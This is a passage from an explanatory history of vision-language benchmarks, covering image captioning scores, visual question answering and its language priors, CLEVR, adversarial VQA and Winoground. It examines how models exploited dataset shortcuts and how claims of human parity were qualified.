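| Trained system from Berkeley | 0.869 | 0.277 |
| People | 0.854 | 0.217 |
| Trained system from Montreal and Toronto | 0.850 | 0.268 |
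| Google's trained system, before its improvements | 0.834 | 0.272 |

The program's score depended on choosing a typical caption from many similar pictures. *Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* and an earlier paper with the same lead author, *Language Models for Image Captioning* (2015), both report that copying a caption from the single most similar photograph earned a BLEU score of only 0.112. Safe captions score well, and a caption that fits 80 similar photographs is likely to be safe.

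When Devlin and colleagues matched photographs by simple features such as outlines and textures, the CIDEr score on their development data fell from 0.90 to 0.23, so the program still had to recognise roughly what was in the picture. But it did not need to be able to compose a new description. A borrowed caption might say that a man is riding a wave on a surfboard, but the program never identified who was riding what, only that the photograph resembled others with captions like that.

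The method worked because the test photographs closely resembled the training photographs. Devlin and colleagues sorted the test pictures into ten groups by how similar they were to the training data. Borrowing captions beat Microsoft's trained system on the most familiar pictures and lost to it on the least familiar. Human judges preferred the trained system, rating 34.0% of its captions at least as good as a human-written one, against 26.5% of the borrowed captions. Devlin and colleagues concluded that the field needed test pictures less like the training pictures and scores that agreed better with human judgement.

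### Easy to mark and hard to game

Zitnick and colleagues used captioning as a case study of how a test of intelligence can go wrong. One of their examples is a photograph of a man looking at a bottle of beer, with nine captions ranging from "A man holding a beer" to longer ones that mention his curly black hair, his white T-shirt or the label he is reading. Many people would prefer the longer captions, but each of those picks out different details, and only the short ones are roughly alike. Zitnick and colleagues argued that if people don't agree on what a good caption should contain, marking captions may be as difficult as writing them.

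Another example is a program's caption for a picture of a giraffe standing on grass next to a tree. The training data contained many similar giraffe pictures that the same caption would fit, so the program may not have detected the giraffe, the grass and the tree and understood how they were arranged, as a reader would naturally assume. Zitnick and colleagues therefore thought that nobody should judge an AI system's output without also looking at its training data.

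The problem may lie in the dataset instead of the task, since programs would have less scope for reusing captions if the collection had fewer near-duplicates. Zitnick and colleagues answered that people everywhere take similar photographs, so even a random sample of pictures from the web would have the same problem. Their point about marking is stronger, because test designers can deliberately choose unusual pictures, as Devlin and colleagues had suggested, but doing so does not settle what a good caption should say.

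They concluded from the case study that a test should be hard to solve but easy to evaluate, and that it should not be solvable through shortcuts. They proposed visual question answering as a task that could meet these demands.

### Microsoft's claim of human parity

By 2018, COCO scores were no longer a useful way to compare programs with people. One program had a CIDEr score of 116.2, while people scored 85.4 (both on a scale 100 times that of the earlier figures). In response, Agrawal, Desai and colleagues (2018) introduced *nocaps*, a benchmark of 15,100 photographs containing nearly 400 kinds of object that COCO's captions rarely or never mention, such as accordions and dolphins. Programs could learn the names of these objects from labelled pictures, but the only captions they could learn from were COCO's. At first, the best program scored 73.1 on the nocaps test, while people scored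 85.3.

The workers who wrote the human captions saw a list of the objects in each picture. In trials without the list, one worker had described a red panda as "a brown rodent". The human baseline therefore represents people with some help. Its score came from comparing one person's caption with ten others.

In October 2020, Microsoft announced that its captioning system had matched human performance on the nocaps test. The system, described in *VIVO* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2020), first used 1.7 million labelled photographs to learn to connect regions of pictures with words, and then learnt to write sentences from COCO's captions. Its overall CIDEr score was 86.6, compared with 85.3 for people.

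| CIDEr on the nocaps test | Microsoft's system | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with only familiar objects | 89.0 | 80.6 |
| Pictures with familiar and new objects | 87.8 | 84.6 |
| Pictures with only new objects | 80.1 | 91.6 |
| All pictures | 86.6 | 85.3 |

The system led overall because it did better than people on pictures with familiar objects. On pictures with only new objects, which the benchmark's makers expected to be the hardest for programs, people were 11.5 points ahead. People also led 14.6 to 12.4 on SPICE, a score that compares the objects, attributes and relations that captions mention.

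The system also would not have passed people overall without being trained towards the score itself. On a separate set of nocaps photographs, where people scored 87.1, it scored 85.3 before a final round of training that rewarded it for scoring well, and 88.3 afterwards.

Microsoft said in its announcement that its system's captions were, in many cases, more accurate than those people write. CIDEr, however, measures how closely a caption resembles captions written by people, not how accurate it is. The company added that the breakthrough did not mean the system would "return perfect results each time". In its product notice, *Azure Cognitive Services has achieved human parity in image captioning* (2020), Microsoft limited the claim to results "as measured by the NOCAPS benchmark", and on its research blog it specified that the system had surpassed the human CIDEr score on the dataset as a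 whole. Harsh Agrawal, one of the benchmark's creators, told The Verge that its metrics "only roughly correlate with human preferences" and that the benchmark covered only a small share of possible visual concepts, remarks repeated in The Next Web's *Microsoft's image-captioning AI is pretty darn good at describing pictures* (2020).

The system was still an improvement. Microsoft's older program had captioned one photograph "A person sitting at a table using a laptop", where the new one wrote "A person using a microscope". But some evidence suggests that human judges would not yet have rated its captions equal to people's. *Paraphrasing Is All You Need for Novel Object Captioning* (2022) reports a study in which people rated captions for 60 nocaps photographs by criteria from the 2015 challenge. The paper's own system did about as well as people, and clearly better than a strong system that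 built on Microsoft's method. The sample was small, and the researchers were testing their own program.

Today researchers still compare captions with human-written ones. They also have vision-language models grade captions directly, or check how many questions about a picture a model can answer from the caption alone, as Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions*.

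## 2015 to 2018: visual question answering and models that ignore the image

The VQA dataset appeared in the same spring as the COCO captioning competition. Agrawal and colleagues presented it as an "AI-complete" task, meaning one so broad that solving it would take something close to general intelligence. Within about a year, other researchers had shown that programs could earn much of their score without using the image.

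### Questions to stump a smart robot

Agrawal and colleagues collected questions about 204,721 photographs from COCO and 50,000 clip-art scenes. The clip art let researchers work on reasoning without first building programs that recognise objects in photographs. For each picture, three online workers each wrote a question, giving 614,163 questions about photographs and 150,000 about clip art. In trials, the team had asked for questions that would be hard for a toddler, an alien or a smart robot, and the robot version drew the most varied and interesting ones. The final instructions described a robot that could name and locate every object, recognise the scene and read people's expressions. Workers had to "stump this smart robot" with a question that any person could easily answer by looking at the picture.

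Ten other workers then answered each question in a brief phrase. For the photographs, about 89% of the answers were a single word. About 38% of the questions had a yes or no answer, and 12% had a number.

Many of the questions were easier than the instructions suggest. Agrawal and colleagues asked workers how old a person would have to be to answer each question in a sample, and the workers judged that a child of eight or younger could answer 55% of them. They put "Is that a bird in the sky?" in the youngest group and thought only an adult could answer "How many calories are in this pizza?" Only 18% of the questions required common sense in the view of at least six in ten workers.

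### Scoring by agreement

Three matching answers out of ten earn full marks, and one or two earn part of them:

score = min(n / 3, 1)

where n is the number of people who gave the same answer. The scoring program first puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes punctuation and articles. After that, only an exact match counts. Agrawal and colleagues avoided softer measures of similarity because these often group words that a test should keep apart, such as "left" and "right". The 2016 survey *Visual Question Answering* gives an example from WUPS, the score that DAQUAR used, which awards 0.91 to "black" when the right answer is "white".

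The survey also includes an example of how exact matching can give correct answers low scores. Ten people looked at a photograph of a dog eating and answered "Where is the dog?" Two wrote "on floor". The other eight each gave a different answer, including "floor", "inside", "by his food" and "near food bowl". A program that answers "on floor" scores 2/3, the highest possible score for this question, and one that answers "floor" scores 1/3. A program that answers "next to its bowl" scores zero, though that is also true.

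In practice the scoring is slightly stricter, because it compares a program's answer with every group of nine people out of the ten and averages the results. This puts programs and people on equal terms, since a person's answer can only be compared with the other nine. If three of the ten people gave the program's answer, it scores 1 against the seven groups that contain all three and 2/3 against the three groups that contain only two, for an average of 0.9. A full score therefore requires four matching answers, and "on floor" actually scores 0.6.

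People scored 83.30% on the photographs overall, with 95.77% on yes/no questions, 83.39% on numbers and 72.67% on everything else. Much of the shortfall comes from wording, since "happy" and "joyful" count as different answers, and people gave an average of 2.7 different answers per question. Some questions also have no single right answer. Four people said yes and six said no when asked "Would you like to fly in that?" People did worst on questions beginning with "why", scoring 21.5%. According to the survey, for over 59% of these questions, fewer than three people gave the same answer.

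The rule can also be too generous. The survey found that for more than 13% of yes/no questions, more than three people answered "yes" and more than three answered "no", so either answer earned full marks. One question asked why a woman standing on her head was strong, and five of ten people answered "yes", so a program that gave this meaningless answer would get full marks.

These quirks make 83.30% a poor measure of the best possible score. It is the average for individuals, who sometimes choose an unusual word, so a program that always gave the most popular answer would beat it without understanding the pictures any better than people do. The VQA dataset did at least come with a human score. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, reviewed 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind and found that 52 gave no human score.

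### The image added little

Agrawal and colleagues also tested people who could not see the image, and others who had a caption instead of the image. They built programs that answered from the question alone and compared them with programs that received both the question and the image.

| Who answered | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, question only | 40.81% | 67.60% | 25.77% | 21.22% |
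| People, question and caption | 57.47% | 78.97% | 39.68% | 44.41% |
| People, question and image | 83.30% | 95.77% | 83.39% | 72.67% |
| Program that always says "yes" | 29.66% | 70.81% | 0.39% | 1.15% |
| Best program, question only | 50.39% | 78.41% | 34.68% | 30.03% |
| Best program, question and image | 57.75% | 80.50% | 36.77% | 43.08% |

The figures for people and programs come from different parts of the data, but the best program scored almost the same on both. On the part where people scored 83.30%, it scored 58.16%. It did about as well with the image as people did with a one-sentence caption.

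Seeing the image raised people's score by more than 42 points and the program's by about seven. The blind program also scored almost ten points higher than people who had to guess without the image. Agrawal and colleagues had taken people's poor guesses as evidence that common sense alone was not enough and that the test needed vision. This held for people, but the program had learnt from hundreds of thousands of questions and answers from the same pool of workers, so it could pick up their habits as well as general facts. Zitnick and colleagues report that people who could not see the image tended to guess "red" when asked about a colour, whereas a program trained on the dataset would learn that "white" was more likely to be right. A blind baseline for a benchmark therefore has to come from a program trained on similar data, and researchers still run such checks on the vision-language models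 of 2026.

The scores for different kinds of question show where the image helped. These are for a simpler pair of programs from the same paper.

| Question begins | Program, question only | Program, question and image | People with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there | 86.50% | 86.37% | 96.43% |
| How many | 43.78% | 40.33% | 86.32% |
| What color | 33.37% | 43.53% | 86.06% |
| What animal | 23.12% | 59.70% | 92.51% |
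| What sport | 37.96% | 81.12% | 95.59% |

The program received a general description of the whole picture, as numbers from a network trained to classify photographs. That is enough to tell a tennis match from a ski slope. Counting the people on the slope requires picking out each of them, and on counting questions the image made the program's answers slightly worse.

Agrawal and colleagues also estimated, without testing any children, that their best program performed "as well as a 4.74 year old child". They took workers' guesses about how old a person would have to be to answer each question, which averaged 8.98 years, and weighted these ages by the program's accuracy. A perfect program would have scored 8.98, and one that got 53% of the answers right at every level of difficulty would have scored close to 4.74. The estimate therefore appears to be little more than the accuracy score expressed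 in years.

### Where the guesses came from

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, measured how much a question's wording revealed about its answer. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a", without reading the rest, scored 87%. "Tennis" was right for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", "2" for 39% of those that began "How many", and "yes" for 98% of those that began "Is there a clock".

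The last figure reflects how the questions were written. The workers were looking at the picture as they wrote, and someone looking at a street without a clock tower is unlikely to ask whether there is one, so the question itself was a clue to the answer. Other patterns came from regularities in the world. The 2016 survey found 73 questions asking "What color are the trees?", and for 70 of them most people answered "green". The query engine of Geman and colleagues would have dropped nearly all of these questions as too predictable.

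Goyal and colleagues concluded that language priors also made very different programs look alike. In the 2016 VQA Challenge, an annual competition on the dataset, the top four entries were within 0.15 points of each other on yes/no questions, but 7 points apart on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor a number.

### Half the question, any image

In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) studied how programs reached their answers. They cut off the end of each question and checked whether the answer stayed the same. They also took 263 questions that each appeared in the dataset with at least 25 different images, and counted how often a program gave the same answer to a question across those images.

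| | Basic program | Leader of the public ranking, June 2016 | Winner of the 2016 challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 57% | 60% |
| Questions with the same answer after only half the words | 40% | 49% | 45% |
| Questions with one answer for at least half the images | 56% | 42% | 40% |

The basic program reached 68% of its full-question accuracy when given only half the question. The two better programs, which put more weight on the parts of the image that seemed relevant to the question, were less likely to give the same answer when the image changed.

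Neither check proves that a program was ignoring the image. A program needs only half of "What sport is being played?" to know what to look for in the image. The same answer can also be right for every picture. People asked "What covers the ground?" only when there was snow on it, so a perfect program would also have said "snow" each time. On questions where the challenge winner gave the same answer for just over half the images, its accuracy was 73%, compared with 60% overall.

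The programs also had trouble combining things they had learnt separately. The basic program's training data included orange safety cones and the colour green, but it failed on a question about green cones. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh could predict about two thirds of its mistakes by measuring how far a question and its image were from the nearest training examples.

### Two pictures for every question

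A clearer test needs cases where the right answer changes with the picture. Zhang, Goyal and colleagues made such cases in *Yin and Yang* (2015) from the clip-art scenes, which are easy to edit. They showed workers a scene with a yes/no question and asked them to change the scene as little as possible so that the answer reversed. For "Is a cloud covering the sun?", a worker could drag the sun into open sky. On the resulting pairs, a program that used only the question did no better than chance.

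Photographs are much harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues looked for a second photograph instead. For each question, they used a neural network to find the 24 images most similar to the original. A worker then picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. "What is the woman doing?", for example, makes sense only if the picture shows a woman. Ten new people answered the question for the new image. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, has about 1.1 million pairs of questions and images.

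The balance was imperfect. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable second photograph, often because the object in question was very small or because the alternative, such as a banana that was not yellow, was rare. For about another 9%, the most common answer was the same for both photographs.

Goyal and colleagues tested existing programs on the new pairs, first as they were and then after retraining.

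| Program | Trained and tested on the original dataset | Trained on the original, tested on pairs | Trained and tested on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.21% | 41.40% | 43.01% |
| Basic program | 54.40% | 47.56% | 51.62% |
| Leader of June 2016 | 57.09% | 50.31% | 54.57% |
| Challenge winner | 60.36% | 54.22% | 59.14% |

The scores of the existing programs fell by six or seven points. The winner's score on yes/no questions fell from 81.20% to 70.40%. Retraining recovered most of the loss, partly because the new training set had about twice as many examples. With a training set of the original size, the winner scored only 56.08% overall. Its lead over the blind program still grew from 12 points to 16, which suggests that it was relying more on the images.

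The pairs also made possible a stricter measure than accuracy. A program that never looks at the image can score 50% by getting one picture in each pair right, so Goyal and colleagues counted how often a program got both right. The leading program of June 2016 did so for 13.5% of pairs when trained on the original data and 17.7% when trained on pairs. After retraining, it still gave the same answer for both pictures about half the time, down from 60%. Its accuracy on single questions, 54.57%, did not show how rarely it could tell two similar photographs apart.

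### Changing the usual answers

Balanced pairs weakened the language priors, but the training and test data still shared them, so models still benefited from learning them. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) redivided the existing questions so that the usual answers differed between training and test data. They called the result VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

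They first grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" went into the same group if the answer to both was "white", but the dog question went into another if its answer was "black". Each group then went entirely into either the training data or the test data. A program might therefore learn that the answer to "What color is the" was usually white, then take a test where it was usually black. In one version, the most common sport was "tennis" in the training data and "skiing" in the test data. Nearly all the words in the test questions also appeared in training, so the test did not depend on unfamiliar vocabulary. They made one version from the original VQA dataset and one from VQA v2. These are the results for the VQA v2 version, with the programs trained from scratch each time.

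| Program | VQA v2, all | VQA-CP v2, all | VQA v2, yes/no | VQA-CP v2, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 43.01% | 15.95% | 67.95% | 35.09% |
| Basic program | 51.61% | 19.73% | 73.06% | 34.25% |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 52.02% | 24.96% | 68.89% | 38.35% |
| Neural Module Networks | 51.62% | 27.47% | 73.38% | 38.94% |
| Challenge winner | 59.71% | 36.33% | 77.91% | 41.01% |

Every program's accuracy fell by more than 23 percentage points. On yes/no questions they all did worse than a coin toss, because the answers they had learnt to give were now usually wrong. On VQA-CP's first version, the winner's accuracy fell from 60.97% to 34.39%.

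The winner clearly used the image to some extent, though. On questions whose answers were not yes, no or a number, its score fell from 51.76% to 40.57%, while the basic program's fell from 39.85% to 14.41%. The basic program and Neural Module Networks were level on VQA v2, the ordinary test, but almost eight points apart on VQA-CP.

The same team built a program called GVQA to make guessing harder. One part lists what is in the image, and another uses the question to decide what kind of answer to give. If the question is "What color is the dog?", the first part never receives the words "What color is the". It looks for the dog and might list "black", "dog" and "furry". The second part determines that the answer should be a colour, so the program outputs "black". GVQA scored 31.30% on VQA-CP v2, against 24.96% for Stacked Attention Networks, the program it was based on. Most of the improvement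 came from yes/no questions. On the first version of the test, the score on questions with other kinds of answer barely rose, from 24.70% to 24.86%.

VQA-CP also had a weakness. The sorting made answers that were common in the training data rare in the test data, and the reverse, so programs could do well by avoiding the answers they had learnt to expect. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) argues that almost all published methods for VQA-CP relied on knowing how the benchmark was built. Most researchers had also tuned their programs on the test data, because the benchmark had no separate data for tuning. To show how much this mattered, the paper tested some deliberately crude methods. One that picked answers at random, using only the first words of the question, beat the best published results on some types of question. Researchers kept using the benchmark, and Peng and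 Wei (2025) reported a new best score on it in *Overcoming Language Priors for Visual Question Answering Based on Knowledge Distillation*.

### Are priors a fault?

Malinowski and Fritz had argued that a good system should use common sense about what it is likely to see, and some language priors, such as the expectation that trees are green, reflect such common sense. Kafle and colleagues warned that discarding the information in natural patterns might be counterproductive, and said testers should instead correct for those patterns during evaluation. Agrawal and colleagues made a similar point about the programs they had analysed in 2016, whose odd behaviour was "in some sense" correct because training had rewarded them for matching the statistics of the data. Discarding priors also lowered performance, with GVQA scoring 4.74 points below Stacked Attention Networks on the original VQA dataset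 and 3.78 points below on VQA v2.

This defence works better for some priors than others. Expecting bananas to be yellow is useful in any kitchen, but the expectation that the answer to "Is there a clock?" is "yes" comes from how the workers wrote their questions, and it would mislead someone checking whether a lost clock was in the room.

A good observer may start with a reasonable guess but changes it when the picture contradicts it. In the VQA paper, people who guessed the answers to "is there" questions without seeing the picture scored 72.48%, and people who saw it scored 96.43%. The simpler program in that paper scored 86.50% without the picture and 86.37% with it, so it guessed better than people did but did not improve when given the picture.

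Kafle and colleagues describe an experiment in which a stronger program, BAN, answered the "How many" questions of VQA-CP with common numbers even more often than those numbers appeared in the training data. If the programs had simply absorbed the patterns in their data, their answers should have followed those patterns roughly in proportion. A person who expects most groups to contain two things can still count a group of five correctly.

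VQA-CP is an imperfect test of this point. Nobody gave people the same training and then reversed the usual answers. A program that never had "black" as the answer to a colour question in training may also recognise a black dog but fail because it cannot recombine what it has learnt. Balanced pairs avoid this objection because the usual answers do not change between training and testing. The leading program of June 2016 still got both pictures in a pair right less than a fifth of the time.

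How much the guessing matters depends partly on what the program is used for. Agrawal and colleagues, who built VQA-CP, still hoped that programs would fall back on priors, such as the usual colour of the sky, when the image left them uncertain. A tool that helps blind people, one of the uses that the VQA dataset's makers had in mind, would usually be right to guess that a banana is yellow, but someone who asks about its colour may want to know whether it is ripe.

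## 2017 to 2022: harder tests and how quickly they were passed

Balanced pairs of photographs made guessing harder, but a wrong answer still did not show which ability a model lacked. A model that miscounts the red chairs in a kitchen may have missed a chair, mistaken a colour or misread the question. In December 2016 a team from Stanford University and Facebook released CLEVR, a test that paired very simple pictures with complicated questions so that most mistakes would come from reasoning. Within six months, models scored higher than people on it.

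### CLEVR: questions as a series of steps

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) introduced a test named after Clever Hans, the horse that had seemed to do arithmetic. It has 100,000 computer-generated pictures and almost a million automatically generated questions. Each picture contains three to ten objects, and each object is a large or small cube, sphere or cylinder, made of shiny metal or matt rubber, in one of eight colours. General knowledge doesn't help with these scenes, because a cube could be any colour.

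A computer made the pictures, so it had a record of every object in them, and Johnson and colleagues could store each question as a list of steps that leads to the answer. A question in CLEVR's style might be "What size is the cylinder left of the metal cube that is left of the big sphere?" Suppose the picture shows, from left to right, a small green cylinder, a brown metal cube, a large blue cylinder, a large red sphere and a grey metal cube.

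| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Find the large sphere | Red sphere |
| Find everything to its left | Green cylinder, brown cube, blue cylinder |
| Keep the metal cube | Brown cube |
| Find everything to its left | Green cylinder |
| Keep the cylinder | Green cylinder |
| Report its size | Small |

A model that skipped the middle steps and looked for any cylinder left of the sphere would find two, and might answer "large".

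The team also threw out questions until the possible answers to similarly worded questions were about equally common. A model that was given only the questions answered about one colour question in eight correctly, which is chance level. It still scored about 47% overall because many questions had only two possible answers.

Models could still take shortcuts on some questions. If both cubes in a picture are brown, a model can answer "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" without finding the cylinder. Johnson and colleagues counted the steps each question actually required for its picture. Accuracy fell as that number rose, but did not depend on the question's length.

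For the human baseline, three online workers answered each of 5,500 questions, and the majority answer was right 92.6% of the time. One person would probably have scored lower. The best model scored 68.5%. It could usually name an object's shape or colour, but it did about as well as chance on questions about whether two objects matched.

### Past the human score in six months

*Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, May 2017) reported 96.9% accuracy for a model with two parts. One part turned a question into a list of steps. The other joined small neural networks, one for each step, and ran the result on the picture. The model was trained on the correct list of steps for all 700,000 training questions, which ordinary questions don't come with. With 18,000 lists it scored 95.4%, and with 9,000 it scored 88.6%, which is below the human score.

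A month later a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, did without the lists. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, divided each picture into a grid and had the model consider every pair of cells in the light of the question:

answer = f ( Σᵢⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q) )

Here oᵢ and oⱼ describe two cells, q is the question, and f and g are small neural networks. Because g runs on every pair, the model has to process the relations between things, which is where the earlier models had failed.

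| Type of question | People | Best model in 2016 | DeepMind's model, June 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there such an object? | 96.6% | 71.1% | 97.8% |
| Counting | 86.7% | 52.2% | 90.1% |
| Comparing two numbers | 86.5% | 73.5% | 93.6% |
| Naming a property | 95.0% | 85.3% | 97.9% |
| Comparing a property of two objects | 96.0% | 52.3% | 97.1% |
| All questions | 92.6% | 68.5% | 95.5% |

### Red cubes and other surprises

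CLEVR included a test of whether models could handle familiar shapes in new colours. In a special version of the training pictures, every cube was grey, blue, brown or yellow, and every cylinder was red, green, purple or cyan. The test pictures swapped the two sets of colours. The best 2016 model's accuracy at naming the colour of a cube or cylinder fell from 85% to 51%. Its accuracy on spheres, which came in all eight colours in both versions, did not fall. The two-part model of 2017 was much stronger, but its overall score also fell, from 96.6% to 73.7%.

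"Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning", which introduced the two-part model, gives a partial explanation. If a model never sees a red cube, nothing in its training shows that "red" refers to colour and not to shape. After further training on 3,000 pictures with the new combinations, the model scored 92.7% on them, though its score on the old combinations dropped to 76.1%. People don't face this ambiguity because they have seen red things in all shapes for years. The model's initial drop on new combinations is still a serious result for a test of human-like understanding, because a person who knows what "red" means can apply it to any object.

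Models also had trouble with familiar phrases in new positions. In CLEVR's questions, phrases like "the same size as the brown cube" occur only in certain positions. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) used them elsewhere, for example to ask about a thing that is both left of one object and the same size as another. Several models that had scored 97% to 99% on CLEVR often failed on the new questions. One of them, built from separate modules designed to be recombined, did badly even when the researchers gave it the correct list of steps for answering a question.

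Questions written by people were harder still. Workers wrote questions about CLEVR's pictures that they thought a smart robot would find difficult, and the researchers discarded any that most other workers got wrong. The version of the two-part model that had scored 95.4% on the automatically generated questions scored 54.0% on these, and 66.6% after further training on similar ones.

Johnson and colleagues had warned at the outset that accuracy on CLEVR was "not an end goal in itself", because a hand-built system could master its small world and be useless outside it. They recommended using it alongside other tests, and it worked well as a tool for finding weaknesses. Scoring above humans on it showed much less than the DeepMind team's phrase "superhuman performance" would suggest.

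### Back to photographs: GQA and NLVR

By 2019, according to Kafle and colleagues, researchers had split into two camps, one building models for photographs and the other for synthetic scenes, and most models did poorly on the other camp's tests. GQA, a dataset from that year, brought CLEVR's long, multi-step questions to photographs. In NLVR, from 2017, a model had to decide whether an English sentence was true of a synthetic picture. Its 2019 successor, NLVR2, switched to photographs because the synthetic pictures had limited the range of what the sentences could express, according to *Trends in Integration of Vision and Language Research* (2019).

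### Human parity on VQA v2

Models took longer to match people on VQA v2, the collection of balanced pairs, than on CLEVR. People scored just under 81% on VQA v2, while the winner of the 2016 challenge scored 59%. Much of the later improvement came from pre-training, where a model first learns from a large general collection of pictures with accompanying text. It might learn to fill in missing words in a caption using the picture, or to tell whether a caption belongs to a picture. It then trains on the test's practice questions.

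| System | Score on VQA v2 |
|---|---|
| LXMERT (2019) | 74.34% |
| VinVL (2021) | 77.45% |
| Winner of the 2021 challenge | 79.34% |
| SimVLM (2021) | 80.34% |
| People | 80.83% |
| Alibaba's system (November 2021) | 81.26% |

*Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes the system from the Chinese company Alibaba that outscored people. Its main part was a set of 46 vision-language models that voted on the answer. Their pre-training data already included questions from GQA, a test from 2019. The team also found groups of questions that these models were unsure about, and added one component for reading text and another for reading clocks. A further network chose which part answered each question. The best single model scored 77.61%, well below the human score.

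| Type of answer | People | Alibaba's system |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 95.48% | 93.55% |
| Number | 81.29% | 72.01% |
| Other | 67.97% | 72.67% |

The system outscored people only in the last group, where they often lose marks for how they word their answers. Its 46 models chose from a fixed list of 3,129 common answers.

Yan and colleagues also sorted 1,000 questions by the abilities they required. The system scored higher than people on the 767 questions that involved everyday knowledge, such as colours, weather and food (83.60% to 80.04%). People scored much higher on reading text in the picture (76.62% to 52.03%) and somewhat higher on counting. The overall result therefore depended on the mix of questions, and people would have outscored the system on a test with more signs and labels to read.

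### Questions written to defeat the models

Five months before Alibaba's announcement, two teams tested the leading models with questions from people trying to make them fail. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) showed online workers a photograph and had them question the winner of the 2020 VQA challenge until it made a mistake. Other workers checked that the model's answer was wrong and the question was fair, and then ten people answered each question. The resulting dataset, AdVQA, has 28,522 questions.

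Workers needed about five attempts and four minutes on average to find a question that a model answered wrongly. They asked for the brand of a television, for example, or how many cartoon drawings were on a cat's tie. Three models correctly counted the two cats in one photograph, but all named the wrong brand for the television in it.

| | VQA v2 | AdVQA |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.78% | 91.18% |
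| The model that workers questioned | 73.56% | 10.33% |
| The same design, trained afresh | 71.36% | 26.64% |
| UNITER, a large pre-trained model | 73.57% | 26.94% |
| M4C, a model that can read text | 67.66% | 33.52% |
| A language model that saw only the question | 39.47% | 26.90% |

These figures make the models look worse than they were, because workers kept only questions that one model had got wrong. The models also could not answer some questions correctly, since the correct answer was "unanswerable" and this was not among the answers they could give. A fairer measure is how often workers fooled the model. They reported doing so with about 44% of their questions, and the checkers confirmed about 38%.

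The way the questions were selected does not fully explain the models' poor results, though. UNITER was not used to choose the questions, yet it did no better than a language model that was not shown the pictures. People did better on AdVQA than on VQA v2, possibly because workers who are trying to fool a model write more specific questions.

In *Adversarial VQA*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2021) built a similar test, AVQA, over several rounds of such questioning. They too found that non-experts could easily fool the best models. They recommended that researchers report scores on both AVQA and VQA v2, because ordinary and adversarial questions measure different things.

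### Winoground: the same words in a different order

A model that recognises a tree and a shopping cart can match a picture to "the tree is in the shopping cart" without working out which is inside which. *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) prevents this with 400 items, each made up of two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. In one item, the captions are "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants".

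The model gives a score s(C, I) for how well caption C fits picture I. If C₀ belongs with I₀ and C₁ with I₁, the rules are:

- Text score: the model must choose the right caption for each picture, so s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₁, I₀) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₀, I₁).
- Image score: it must choose the right picture for each caption, so s(C₀, I₀) > s(C₀, I₁) and s(C₁, I₁) > s(C₁, I₀).
- Group score: it must do both.

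The text score and the image score each require two correct binary choices, so the chance level is 25% for each. For the group score, both correct pairs must score higher than both incorrect ones. The four pairs can be ranked in 24 ways, and the correct pairs take the top two places in four of them, so the chance level is one in six.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
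| Chance | 25% | 25% | 16.67% |
| Best model on each measure | 38.0% | 20.5% | 14.5% |

Models could score below chance because their errors were systematic. A model that prefers one of the two pictures regardless of the caption gets an image score of zero on that item. Most of the models got a group score of zero on items whose two pictures came from the same photo series. The model ViLT responded to a brown dog just as strongly when the caption mentioned a white dog.

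The human baseline was conservative. Workers saw one picture and one caption at a time and said whether they matched. All ten accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both pictures in its item, although the child was looking through the glass in one and only holding it in the other. Thrush and colleagues thought people would score much higher if they saw both pictures and both captions side by side. Some items also test more than word order. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis that found 19.5% of items required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual wording.

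Researchers have since reported a result above the human score, but it depends on the scoring method. In *Test-Time Matching*, a 2026 conference paper, Zhu, Zhang and Tang argue that the usual rules understate what models can do, and propose scoring how well a model matches the whole group of pictures and captions. Suppose a model gives the plants caption 0.9 with its own picture and 0.6 with the other, and gives the lightbulb caption 0.5 with its own picture and 0.4 with the other. It fails the text score because it scores the plants caption higher than the lightbulb caption for the lightbulb picture (0.6 against 0.5). But the correct pairing adds up to 1.4 and the incorrect one to 1.0, so the model has enough information to match the four items correctly.

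Random guessing would also find the correct pairing half the time, so this test is easier. Zhu and colleagues say that a "simple overfitting step", which adjusts the model to particular items, turns success under their rule into success under the usual ones. With this step, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 became the first model to exceed the estimated human score on Winoground. This is good evidence that the model detects the difference between the two pictures, but weaker evidence that it would judge a single new picture and caption as reliably as a person.

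### Shortcuts or real progress?

Kafle and colleagues wrote in 2019 that scores rivalling people's were misleading and came from flaws in the benchmarks. The errors models made with red cubes are consistent with this, and so is Alibaba's lead on questions where people disagree about wording.

Shortcuts in the questions can't explain the whole rise in VQA v2 scores. A model that saw only the questions scored 43% in 2016, and a much stronger language model, also without the pictures, scored 39% in 2021. Over those five years, the best score with the pictures rose from 59% to 81%. Better guessing from the wording should have raised the question-only scores too. The training data and test questions varied somewhat between these experiments, and question-only scores cannot reveal shortcuts in the pictures, but these alone are unlikely to explain a 22-point gain.

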